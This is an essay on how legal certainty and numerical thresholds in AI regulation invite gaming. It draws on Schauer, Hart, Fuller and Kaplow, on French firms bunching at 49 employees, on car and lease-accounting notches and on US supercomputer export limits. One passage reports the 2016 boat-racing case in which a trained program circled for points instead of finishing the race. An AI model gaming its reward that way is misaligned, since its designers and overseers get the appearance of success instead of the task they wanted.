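# Legal certainty and gameable thresholds in AI regulation

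## Rules, standards and proxies

Laws on artificial intelligence must specify which systems, companies and transactions they cover. A legislature can do this with a number, for example by regulating AI models whose training took more than a set quantity of arithmetic, or chips that compute faster than a set speed. It can also write a fixed definition of the software it means to cover, or describe the danger in general terms and leave an agency or a court to decide later who was covered. Companies that expect to fall under such laws often ask for a number or a definition, because they want to know whether they are covered before they spend money. But the risk that worried lawmakers seldom begins exactly at the number. Legal theorists debated this trade-off, mostly using examples about cars, long before anyone regulated AI.

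A legislature that wants safe roads can set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour or order people to drive safely. The speed limit is a *rule*, a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before people act. The order to drive safely is a *standard*, whose content a court or agency settles afterwards, once there has been a crash or a ticket. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) compared a police officer's job under each. An officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 has to measure speeds, but has no say over which speed is unlawful or who deserves an excuse. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" must decide each time what safe driving is.

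Speed is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the law uses in place of danger, and 55 is the *threshold*, the value at which the legal duty begins. Lawyers call this sort of rule a *bright line* because a driver can apply it by checking one observable fact. The fit is never exact, so a careful driver doing 60 on an empty, dry road breaks the law, while a driver doing 50 in freezing fog may not. Judged by its purpose, a rule is *over-inclusive* when it covers harmless cases and *under-inclusive* when it misses harmful ones. Schauer's own example, the minimum driving age of sixteen, is both, because some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and plenty of adults drive badly.

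On Schauer's account, a speed limit of 55 is a rule because officials apply it even when its purpose is not at stake. If an officer may let a careful driver exceed the limit for that reason, it is only a rule of thumb. A real rule is an "entrenched" generalisation, which gives officials a reason to decide by its terms even where those terms produce the wrong answer. The US Supreme Court applied a statute's terms very strictly in *United States v. Locke* (1985). Congress had required certain filings "before December 31", evidently by a drafting slip. The claimants filed on December 31, and the Court held that they were late.

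An over-inclusive rule is easier to repair than an under-inclusive one. Suppose a restaurant has a sign that reads "No dogs allowed". A manager who lets in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and few people would object. A manager who turns away a customer with a bear, reasoning that the sign must cover bears too, claims a larger power, because the text doesn't forbid bears. Schauer cautions that this contrast depends on a view about which official mistakes are worse. It still matters for regulated companies. An agency has the least freedom to improvise when a firm stays just below a threshold while posing the same risk as firms above it, and it will usually have to amend the text.

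### Vehicles in the park

Words, like numbers, can be proxies. In 1958 the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes. He concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He was answering the legal realists, American scholars who doubted that legal rules settle much. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought the realists had spent so long on difficult appeals that they underrated how often the law is clear.

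In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958) disputed the idea that the core meaning of a rule's words can settle how the rule applies. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in a park that bans vehicles. The truck is a vehicle in any ordinary use of the word, yet nobody can tell whether the rule ought to exclude it without asking what the rule is for. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, is asleep sitting upright. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the law makes the passenger guilty and the man with the pillow innocent. Fuller suggested that a judge could decide the opposite and still be faithful to the law.

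Arguments over regulatory text still divide along this line. A company whose product falls just outside a definition will rely on the words, and the agency that wrote the definition will point to its purpose. A numerical threshold shrinks the penumbra of unclear cases, because everyone agrees that 54.9 is less than 55, though they may disagree about how to measure the quantity. It also leaves little room to argue about purpose.

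A rule can be clearly worded and still fit its purpose badly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, illustrates this with Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park. If the town's only worry were diesel fumes, the ban would be over-inclusive, because many vehicles emit none. If the worry were loud music, the ban would be under-inclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand. Defining "vehicle" more precisely would fix neither problem.

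### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the standard economic treatment of the choice between rules and standards. It distinguishes the two only by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow usually illustrates this with pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of hazardous substances and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

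Either way, somebody has to find out which substances are dangerous. Under the rule, the government does the research once, before it publishes the list, so rules cost more to write. Under the standard, each company does its own research or guesses, and then each court repeats the work, so standards cost more to follow and to apply. A list is also easier to read, so more companies learn what the law requires. As a result, fewer abandon harmless activities out of fear or go ahead with harmful ones because they expect to get away with it.

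A rule has to be written only once, but it saves effort every time somebody uses it, so rules are most worthwhile for situations that arise often. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, compares the fluids that dry cleaners use with chemicals that hardly anyone uses. Many small shops face the same question about disposing of the fluids and could not answer it alone, so the government should settle it in advance. For the rare chemicals, most of the situations a rule would have to cover may never arise.

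Some invented figures make the argument concrete. Suppose that writing a rule costs $5 million, that a standard costs next to nothing to write, and that each application under the standard costs $250,000 more than it would under the rule, counting studies, lawyers and officials' time. After *n* applications the rule is the cheaper form if

250,000 × *n* > 5,000,000, that is, if *n* > 20.

The standard is better by $2.5 million with ten applications, but the rule is better by $45 million with two hundred. Kaplow counts it as an application when a company consults the law to decide what to do, so a rule can be in heavy use even if no case about it reaches the courts.

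For AI, the theory can favour a standard in some areas and a rule in others. Only a few companies train frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day, so a regulator could study them one at a time, and a standard might well be cheaper. Advanced chips change hands in a great many transactions, and customs officers cannot judge each shipment individually, so a rule should be much cheaper there.

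Counting how often a standard for models would be applied is harder than it looks, however. If developers cannot easily see whether the law covers them, every start-up and university laboratory that trains a model has to work out whether the standard applies to it, and each of those inquiries counts as an application. A threshold that clearly excludes small developers, combined with a standard for the few companies above it, would avoid most of those inquiries.

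Rules also become outdated, and each revision adds to their cost. On the same figures, if a revision costs $2 million, a rule that needs three revisions costs $11 million in total and saves money only above 44 applications. If it is revised every year, it needs eight applications a year just to cover the revisions. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a safety device whose price is falling. A rule that excuses manufacturers who leave the device out may be right one year and wrong the next, while a standard that requires cost-justified precautions is right in both. Computing is a hard case. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* puts the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a common test set at $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At that pace, a fixed quantity of computing power soon corresponds to a quite different level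 of ability.

Kaplow is not much worried that rules become outdated. He points out that legislatures often revise tax codes, which are among the most rule-like laws, and that a rule gives useful guidance until it is revised. Standards also change, but without an announcement, which makes it harder for companies to predict what the law requires. His point is consistent with Korobkin's, since what matters is how many times a law is applied between revisions. For a law about AI, the time between revisions may be short.

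Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can be crude, such as a limit of 55 miles per hour on every road, or detailed, such as a table of limits by vehicle weight, road and weather. Standards also vary in detail once courts apply them. A traffic court that spends four minutes on each "drive safely" case will consider little besides speed, while a court with expert witnesses might consider tyres, sightlines and reaction times. Kaplow argues that standards could take everything into account, as people tend to assume they do, only if adjudicators had unlimited time. He adds that a tax code draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked to set a fair tax. The crudeness of a threshold is therefore, by itself, only an argument for a more detailed rule. Detail need not burden everyone, either, since most drivers can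 ignore complicated rules on routes for hazardous cargo because they never carry any.

Actual laws fall between pure rules and pure standards, and Korobkin describes how they can shift towards one or the other. A speed limit gradually becomes a standard if judges keep excusing speeders for unpredictable reasons. If courts treat an earlier decision as settling that a flat without heating is uninhabitable, the landlord's vague duty to provide a "habitable" flat now contains a rule about heating. A law's wording therefore does not settle whether it works as a rule or a standard in practice. Kaplow observes that when everyone knows the courts will rely on a particular government study, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost as if the study were part of the text.

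Lawmakers can also choose a middle course deliberately by using a *rebuttable presumption*. Under the law, a conclusion then follows automatically from some fact, but evidence can overturn it. A company knows from the fact alone how the authorities will initially treat it, and can still show that the fact is misleading in its case.

### What legal certainty protects

*Legal certainty* is the ability to know in advance what the law requires and whether it applies to you. The most obvious reason to value it is fair notice, since it is unjust to punish people for breaking a rule that had not been set. It also favours equal treatment, because two companies that do the same thing should get the same answer whichever official handles the case. Companies also have a commercial reason to want it. Kaplow reports the finding that uncertainty about an all-or-nothing liability rule tends to produce too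 much care, as when doctors order needless tests for fear of a lawsuit, though very great uncertainty can produce too little.

Schauer considers predictability an "often overstated" virtue and puts more weight on controlling officials, for two reasons. First, an official who is free to depart from a rule whenever it seems silly will sometimes be wrong about that, and a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand is better than one that makes ten, even if each of the six looks absurd on its own. Second, some decisions belong to someone other than the official. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators, and Congress may not raise it to thirty-five on the ground that people now mature later, even if Congress would be right. *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer 1991), published the same year, makes the full case for rules as a way of dividing power among decision-makers. This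 argument gives legislators a reason to want a bright line in AI regulation even when no company has asked for one.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats legal certainty as a binding general principle of EU law. Since the 1980s it has held that EU rules must be clear and their application foreseeable, and that this requirement is stricter where the rules can cost people money. The principle does not require laws to use numerical thresholds. EU competition law, for example, forbids the "abuse" of a dominant market position and leaves the European Commission and the courts to work out what that means.

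The nearest American equivalent to the principle of legal certainty is the vagueness doctrine, which the courts derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process. It lets a court strike down a law so unclear that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or that officials can enforce it as they please. In 1982, in a case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court explained that economic regulation faces a looser test, partly because a business can consult the law beforehand and ask the regulator what it means. The Sherman Act has forbidden contracts "in restraint of trade" since 1890 without setting any threshold. A company that asks an American agency for a bright line is therefore usually making a policy argument, not claiming a constitutional right.

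The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows the problems vague criminal laws can cause. It makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that, read literally, this covers sharing a password with a partner or looking at social media at work. Courts eventually interpreted the terms more narrowly, and a federal appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

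All of these protections concern whether people can find the line. A perfectly clear line in the wrong place satisfies every one of them.

### When the proxy comes loose

A company that knows exactly where a duty begins can work out how to stay just short of it. Kaplow acknowledges that, with tax evasion, more detail in advance may simply help evaders, and some uncertainty can be useful. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control.

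A chip's score on some measure of speed is a fair guide to what the chip can do as long as no law refers to the score, because designers have no reason to favour it over usefulness. Once a legal duty depends on the score, they have such a reason. *Gaming* means lawfully changing the proxy while leaving the underlying risk about the same. Officials can make a different mistake by treating control of the proxy as the goal. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that lawmakers guard against this by stating the proxy's purpose in the text of the law.

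The article takes its title from AI safety research, where "misspecification" means that designers asked a system for something other than what they wanted. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race. The program learned to drive in tight circles, repeatedly collecting the same power-ups, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire, and it scored far more than it would have by finishing. In the legal version, winning the race corresponds to the legislature's purpose, the points to the text of the law, and the boat's behavior to the law's effects once officials have interpreted and enforced it. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy and the proxy fails.

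One of the article's examples is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circuit. An object counts as being in orbit only after at least one full circuit, so the missile did not breach the treaty. It could also evade the American early-warning system, so the United States had to extend its warning network. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to an explicit ban on fractional orbital missiles.

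A proxy can also fail when nobody exploits it. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, which defined them as vehicles that used computers and sensors to drive themselves without active human intervention. Commentators soon noticed that automatic collision avoidance, by then common in new cars, met the definition. The legislature had to repeal the law and pass another. Ordinary technical progress can also make a proxy fail over time, as it did with American controls on supercomputer exports in the 1990s.

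A badly fitting threshold is therefore not, by itself, evidence that industry persuaded lawmakers to adopt it. Kaplow mentions that regulators may care more about their own costs of writing and applying rules than about anyone else's, and an agency with a small staff has good reason to favor a number it can check. Finding out whether a demand for certainty produced a threshold that companies could game requires answering four questions about each law.

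1. Who asked for certainty, and how did the text change? A number that was already in the first draft cannot be the result of a later request. A general standard that gave way to a fixed definition after companies objected may be.
2. Which proxy resulted? Some are much cheaper to alter than others. A company can reword a product description in an afternoon, but it cannot easily train a leading model with a tenth of the computing power.
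3. How did companies respond? They may have redesigned products to sit just under the line, moved the activity elsewhere, complied, or done nothing that anyone can detect.
4. What happened to the link between the proxy and the risk? If it weakened, the cause may be gaming, but it may equally be technical change or a drafting mistake that would have done the same damage had no company ever asked for anything.

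## How firms respond to a clear threshold

A firm saves money by staying just below a threshold when doing so costs less than complying with the duties that begin there. A simple economic model is enough to predict which firms will do this.

### The arithmetic of stopping short

Suppose that a law imposes duties costing *C* on every firm whose proxy, such as its headcount, reaches the threshold *T*. Without the law, each firm would choose its own preferred value, *m\**. Settling for a lower value costs the firm a little if it moves a short way and much more if it moves far. A simple formula for that loss is

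(*k*/2)(*m\** − *m*)²,

where *m* is the value the firm actually chooses and *k* measures how expensive the proxy is to move.

A firm whose preferred value lies above *T* has two sensible options. It can keep that value and pay *C*, or it can stop just below *T* and lose (*k*/2)(*m\** − *T*)². Choosing a value in between makes no sense, because the firm would pay for the duties and still give up part of what it wanted. So it stops below the line if

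(*k*/2)(*m\** − *T*)² < *C*, that is, if *m\** < *T* + √(2*C*/*k*).

Let *T* be 100, *C* be $1 million and *k* be 0.02, with losses also in millions. The square root, √(2*C*/*k*), is then 10, so firms that would have chosen values between 100 and 110 stop just short of 100. A firm that wanted 106 loses $360,000 by stopping, less than the $1 million the duties would cost. A firm that wanted 112 would lose $1.44 million, so it pays for the duties. An official who plotted every firm's value would see a spike just under 100, which economists call *bunching*, then an empty stretch up to 110 and nothing unusual above that. Because of the square root, the band widens slowly as the duties become more expensive. Duties that cost four times as much would only double its width.

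The cost of moving the proxy can change much more. In the first case, a firm that cuts its proxy gives up something it values. Now suppose the firm finds another way to get what the proxy provided, so that it bears only the cost of switching. If that makes cutting the proxy a hundred times cheaper, *k* falls to 0.0002, the square root rises to 100, and the band runs from 100 to 200. Of a hundred firms spread evenly over that range, about ten would have stopped below the threshold before, and practically all of them do now.

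The substitute also determines how much the threshold reduces risk. Suppose a firm's capability, meaning whatever makes its activity dangerous, is the proxy plus the substitute, *R* = *m* + *s*. A firm that wanted 150 cuts its proxy to just under 100 and adds 50 of the substitute, which leaves its capability at 150. The same holds for any firm in the band, because *T* + (*m\** − *T*) = *m\**. If the substitute replaced only 60 per cent of the cut, capability would fall to 130, so the law would reduce the risk even though the firm escaped its duties. Where no substitute exists, a firm that wanted 106 reduces its capability to 100.

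Bunching therefore reveals that firms noticed the line, but an official needs other evidence to learn whether they became any less dangerous.

### Forty-nine employees

France has an unusually clear spike in the number of firms just below a size threshold. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, an elected staff body with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll. It must also set up a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, and report its employment contracts to the government every month. Large lay-offs also cost it more.

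Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effect of these duties using tax records covering about 2.2 million firms a year between 1995 and 2007, concentrating on some 200,000 manufacturers. Normally the number of firms falls along a smooth curve as size increases, but in the French records the curve breaks at 50 employees. More firms than expected have between 46 and 49 employees, fewer than expected have between 50 and about 58, and then the curve resumes at a lower level. The firms just below the threshold also look unusually productive, as one would expect if some of them had chosen not to grow.

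The economists used the break to estimate the cost of the duties, with a comparison much like the one above. Their model adds a cost that rises with every worker. They estimated this cost from the lower curve beyond the gap and put it at the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labor. The estimate depends on how quickly returns diminish as a firm grows, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent. They calculated that the duties cost France 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

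All of this relies on the headcount that firms report on their tax returns. French employers also file a separate payroll record for each employee, and mistakes in these records can bring heavy fines. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) used the payroll records to recalculate every firm's headcount under the tax form's definition, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

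Many firms evidently grew past 50 employees and went on declaring 49. About half of the firms just under the threshold declared fewer employees than their payroll records showed, and the share jumped to about 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, those with 51 to leave out two, and the pattern continued among firms with more than 70.

The tax form is a convenient place for a firm to understate its headcount, because a wrong figure there carries no tax penalty and labor inspectors work from other definitions of size. But it is often the only figure the public can see, so a trade union looking for firms that ought to have a works council will pass over one that declares 49. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from around 25 to 60 per cent once the *declared* number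 passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and thought it unlikely to matter much. They argued that workers with contracts and pension rights are hard to hide, and that France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more workers. They also noted that investment and annual hours per worker both rise just below the threshold, with hours going from about 1,650 to 1,710, which suggests that firms were using machines and overtime instead of hiring. Their cost estimates from payroll data were similar.

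These replies do not undermine the main finding. Firms could report every worker to the social security system and still put a smaller number on a different form, so they did not have to hide anybody. Investment per worker is also ambiguous evidence. If a firm with 55 workers declares 49 and reports its investment honestly, its investment per worker looks 12 per cent higher than it is. The payroll estimates give some reason to think that some firms still held back from hiring. But the figure of 3.4 per cent of GDP assumes that firms above the threshold carry out their duties, and many apparently did not.

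The model's *k* was close to zero, since writing down another number takes almost no effort. False reporting is unlawful, however, so it was not gaming. The duties apply when a firm's legal count of full-time equivalents exceeds the threshold for at least twelve months in three years, and a false tax return does not change that count. An inspector could have caught the false returns by comparing the two sets of records, but moving the threshold to 40 or 60 would not have helped.

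Thresholds elsewhere have had weaker effects on firm size. Garicano and colleagues mention research on Italy, Sri Lanka and India in which firms grew more slowly just below a threshold but the overall size distribution hardly changed. Uneven enforcement or the large number of thresholds may explain this.

### Cars and leases

Car makers have less freedom in the figures they declare because they must follow a federal test procedure. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which dates from 1978, charges $1,000 for a new car rated just below 22.5 miles per gallon and nothing for one rated at 22.5. The tax rises in further steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Economists call a step like this a notch. Over 12,000 miles a year, a car that gets 22.4 miles per gallon uses only about 2.4 gallons more than one that gets 22.5, but it is taxed $1,000 more.

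Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that manufacturers adjusted their cars' fuel economy ratings precisely enough to land just on the favorable side of these steps. Manufacturers did the same with the fuel economy labels that the government requires on new cars, which round the rating to a whole number.

The car makers changed the rating, but the rating closely tracks the harm that the tax is meant to reduce. A car that moves from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon does burn slightly less fuel. The loss to society is mostly that engineers focus on cars near a tax step when a larger improvement to some other car might have been cheaper. The tax's definition of a car creates a larger loophole because it leaves out pickup trucks and most sport utility vehicles. A buyer who switches from a taxed saloon to an untaxed truck may well burn more fuel.

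Lease accounting is closer to the model's case of a perfect substitute. A company that borrows to buy an aircraft has to show the debt on its balance sheet, where lenders and investors can see it. For decades, a company that leased the aircraft could keep the obligation off its balance sheet unless the lease was effectively a purchase. American rules decided this partly with numerical thresholds. A lease counted as a purchase if it ran for at least 75 per cent of the asset's useful life, or if the payments were worth at least 90 per cent of the asset's value.

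Suppose an airline leases an aircraft worth $100 million. If the promised payments are worth $90 million today, the debt appears in its accounts. If its lawyers reduce that value to $89.9 million, the debt does not appear, although the airline flies the same aircraft, owes almost the same amount, and poses the same risk to its lenders.

Experiments can test whether a vaguer rule would have prevented this. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked financial executives to classify a hypothetical lease, varying the precision of the standard and the strength of the company's audit committee. The executives reported more aggressively under the precise standard. *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting* notes that this contradicts the natural expectation that less room for judgment leaves fewer opportunities to manipulate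 the accounts. A review of the research by the consultancy Brattle, *How principles based accounting standards impact litigation* (2017), reports that nearly 100 executives took part and suggests fear of litigation as a possible reason for caution under the less precise standard. If a shareholder sues, an executive who relied on judgment has to defend that judgment instead of pointing to the result of a numerical test.

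Other evidence makes the result look less general. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, ran a similar experiment in which experienced financial managers had a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet. Moving to principles restrained them only when their auditor also thought in terms of principles. What executives choose in a hypothetical case may also differ from what their companies do. *The standard-setters’ toolkit* examined actual retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, some of which had changed accounting standards. Neither dropping the numerical tests nor explicitly requiring companies to follow a principle made them put materially more leases on the balance sheet.

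One explanation is that accountants who have used 75 and 90 per cent for years may keep using them after the text has changed, which would turn the vague standard back into a rule, as Korobkin described. Enforcement may matter as well. In the model in Schantl and Wagenhofer's *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2021), principles produce more relevant reports but are harder to enforce, so the choice between principles and rules depends on the penalties behind them. Standard-setters eventually stopped sorting leases this way. Since 2019, large companies have had to put nearly all leases longer than twelve months on the balance sheet, so the remaining bright line is at twelve months.

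### Do firms ask for precision in order to avoid the law?

In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), the British legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan argued that precise rules serve the people they are supposed to control. Companies press for clear and predictable law, and then their lawyers use its exact wording to design transactions that fall outside it. McBarnet and Whelan called this "creative compliance". A regulator who responds with a broad principle soon faces complaints about uncertainty, and any guidance issued to address them gives companies new wording to work around.

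McBarnet based the argument on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes rigid rules as "recipes for avoidance" and gives the example of a scheme that many well-known British companies used in the 1980s. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts. Company B counted as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. So A would take half the shares and its bank the other half, and each would appoint half of the directors, but A's directors would have two votes each. A therefore won every vote at B without meeting either test, and could use B for heavy borrowing that A's own shareholders never saw. In 1989 Parliament replaced the definition with a broader one based on actual dominance.

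The companies needed an exact definition, because under a vague one they could not have been sure that two votes per director would work.

Some firms exploit precise rules, but this does not establish why firms ask for them. A company that intends to comply also wants to know where the line is, and its letter to the regulator will read much like one from a company that intends to get around it. McBarnet herself treats creative compliance as a matter of attitude and resources as well as drafting, and notes that regulators also complain about firms exploiting uncertainty. A regulator can learn more from what firms do after it grants the request than from the request itself.

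In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the American tax scholar David Weisbach objected to Kaplow's reasoning, on which a sensible drafter writes rules for common transactions and spends little on rare ones, even if the rule happens to tax them wrongly. Weisbach argued that a tax rule changes how often a transaction occurs. If a rare transaction carries too little tax, advisers will notice and sell it widely, and it will become common. This argument doesn't depend on anybody's motives for seeking a rule.

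McBarnet's history of British bonuses shows firms adapting to each new rule. Employers owe national insurance contributions on wages, but at one time they owed none on shares, so financial firms started paying large bonuses in shares that staff could sell the same day. The government extended the charge to any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms then began paying bonuses in fine wine, which staff could also sell quickly but which was not traded on a recognised exchange. Before then, hardly any drafter would have thought to include a clause on pay in wine.

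Weisbach's point undermines the previous section's break-even calculation, which takes the number of applications as given. Suppose a rule mistakenly exempts an unusual transaction that ten firms a year would carry out anyway, costing the public $100,000 each time. Spending $2 million to close the gap looks wasteful when the harm is $1 million a year and the transaction may die out. But if the exemption attracts two thousand firms, the harm is $200 million a year, and the firms may have found another gap by the time the amendment takes effect. A standard that taxes the substance of a transaction attracts fewer firms because no adviser can promise that the scheme will work.

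Weisbach's argument applies where firms can cheaply copy a transaction, such as a contract or a bonus, but much less where the rare case is a physical product that takes years to design. A standard can also make an honest firm pay for legal advice on an unusual transaction because other firms have abused similar ones.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite went further and disputed the assumption that rules are always more certain than principles. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), he argued that rules give more certainty where the regulated activity is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but that principles give more where it is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests. In a complex field like this, each rule invites avoidance, and avoidance leads to another rule, until nobody can predict how the rules together apply to a new case, even if each one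 is clear.

In Braithwaite's field research on nursing homes, American inspectors worked with hundreds of detailed requirements and Australian inspectors with 31 broad standards, yet independent Australian raters of the same home agreed with one another remarkably often. The American inspectors could not check everything, so each tended to concentrate on different items. Korobkin gives a simpler reason why a standard might be easy to follow. If it refers to ordinary practice in an industry, it may take less effort than a complicated rule, because a manufacturer already knows how its competitors dispose of their waste. A standard that requires a full weighing of costs and benefits takes more work, because the manufacturer would have to study health risks, the neighborhood and alternative sites before it could predict what the standard requires.

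Braithwaite's principles work only if inspectors and firms already share an idea of what good conduct looks like. Nursing homes have had a long time to develop one. A new industry has no settled practice, and the complexity and speed that make rules unreliable there may also delay agreement about what a principle means. A law with a single numerical threshold, unlike one with a thousand provisions, may also stay perfectly clear, leaving avoidance as its only problem.

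### What an unclear law costs

A vague threshold, which a regulator might choose to discourage avoidance, can produce the excessive or insufficient care that Kaplow mentions. This standard economic objection to vagueness comes from Richard Craswell and John Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), which explains why the problem can arise even when a firm must pay for all the harm it causes if a court finds against it.

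A firm that might escape liability bears only part of the harm it causes, so it has a reason to spend less on care. But more care also improves its chance of escaping liability altogether, which is a reason to spend more than the care itself is worth. Suppose a firm spends *x* million dollars on care and the expected harm is 100/*x* million dollars. The total cost of care and harm is lowest when *x* is 10. If the law clearly requires the firm to spend 10 million dollars, it spends that amount.

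Now suppose that the court might set the requirement anywhere between 5 and 15, with every value equally likely. The firm's chance of liability is (15 − *x*)/10, and it minimises

*x* + (15 − *x*)/10 × 100/*x*,

which happens when *x* is about 12.2. The firm spends over a fifth too much. If the court's decision were instead a coin toss that the firm's behavior could not influence, it would minimise *x* + 50/*x* and spend only about 7.1. Under moderate uncertainty a little extra spending buys a lot of safety from the court, and under great uncertainty it buys almost none.

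A vague threshold does not stop firms from avoiding the law either. In the bunching model, if firms know only that an official will later set the threshold between 75 and 125, their response depends on how expensive the proxy is to move. When it is expensive (*k* = 0.02), the spike disappears, and a firm that wanted 110 trims its proxy to 109 and risks being covered. When a cheap substitute exists (*k* = 0.0002), a firm that wanted 150 can drop to 75 and be sure of escaping the duties. This costs it about $560,000, less than the $1 million the duties would cost. Nearly all the firms that wanted anything up to 175 do the same, and the substitute leaves them as dangerous as before.

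A standard prevents this substitution only if the official assesses the capability itself, including what the substitute contributes. The firm then has to give up real capability to escape its duties, which costs it as much as it did before the substitute was available. The standard's vagueness does not help prevent substitution, but the regulator accepts it in order to judge the substance.

Firms can also manipulate a standard in a way that a rule does not allow. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) analysed a case where firms know their compliance costs but the regulator does not, using bank capital as their example. A regulator who sets a rule in advance has to guess the cost. One who announces a standard can first learn from what banks do, but banks that guess wrong about what the standard will require will either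 have spent too much or have to pay for late adjustments.

Setting a capital requirement after observing how banks behave can work well when there are many small banks. No single bank has much effect on the regulator's conclusion, so the regulator can learn from their behavior and set a better requirement. With one large bank, this approach can work badly. Suppose high capital brings the public a benefit of 10 and costs the bank 6, or 11 if the bank adds it late. The bank starts with low capital because it expects that a regulator who cares about total welfare will not demand a change that costs 11 for a benefit of 10. The bank saves 6, and the public loses the benefit of 10. A rule announced beforehand would have produced the high capital at a cost of 6.

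The rule is also risky because the bank's costs might really be high. If compliance would cost the bank 14, forcing it to comply wastes 4, the same amount the rule gains if compliance costs 6. On these figures, the regulator should impose the rule only if it thinks the bank is more likely to have low costs than high ones.

Kaplow's comparison of writing and application costs therefore leaves out one effect of the number of firms. The small number of frontier AI developers seemed to favor a standard, but it also puts them in much the same position as the large bank. If they build an expensive system before the regulator has decided what it must include, the cost of rebuilding it becomes an argument against requiring much.

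## US export controls on AI chips

An American company needs a government license to export certain goods, even to an ordinary business. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list of these goods and reviews license applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. For computers and chips, the list relies mainly on numerical thresholds. The government wants to keep computing power away from foreign weapons programs, but it cannot track what every buyer does with a machine, and the machine's speed is much easier to check.

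### Supercomputers in the 1990s

In 1991 the US government classified a computer as a supercomputer, and controlled its export, if it could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As computers became much faster, the Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three more times, reaching 85,000 by early 2001, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. In January 2002 the Bush administration announced a limit of 190,000, according to the General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (2002).

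The increases kept the limit from covering ordinary computers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. The slowest of these was thirty times as fast as the minimum for a supercomputer under the government's 1991 definition.

Raising the limit did not address the opposite problem, that buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled machines one at a time. The limit for China and Russia was then 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers had already built clusters of ordinary components that reached about 70,000. The report showed a cluster at a research centre in India, a country under the same limit as China. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear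 weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software its operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. But no limit on a single machine could have solved the problem. A lower limit would have put office computers under license, and buyers could still have linked more machines that were even slower.

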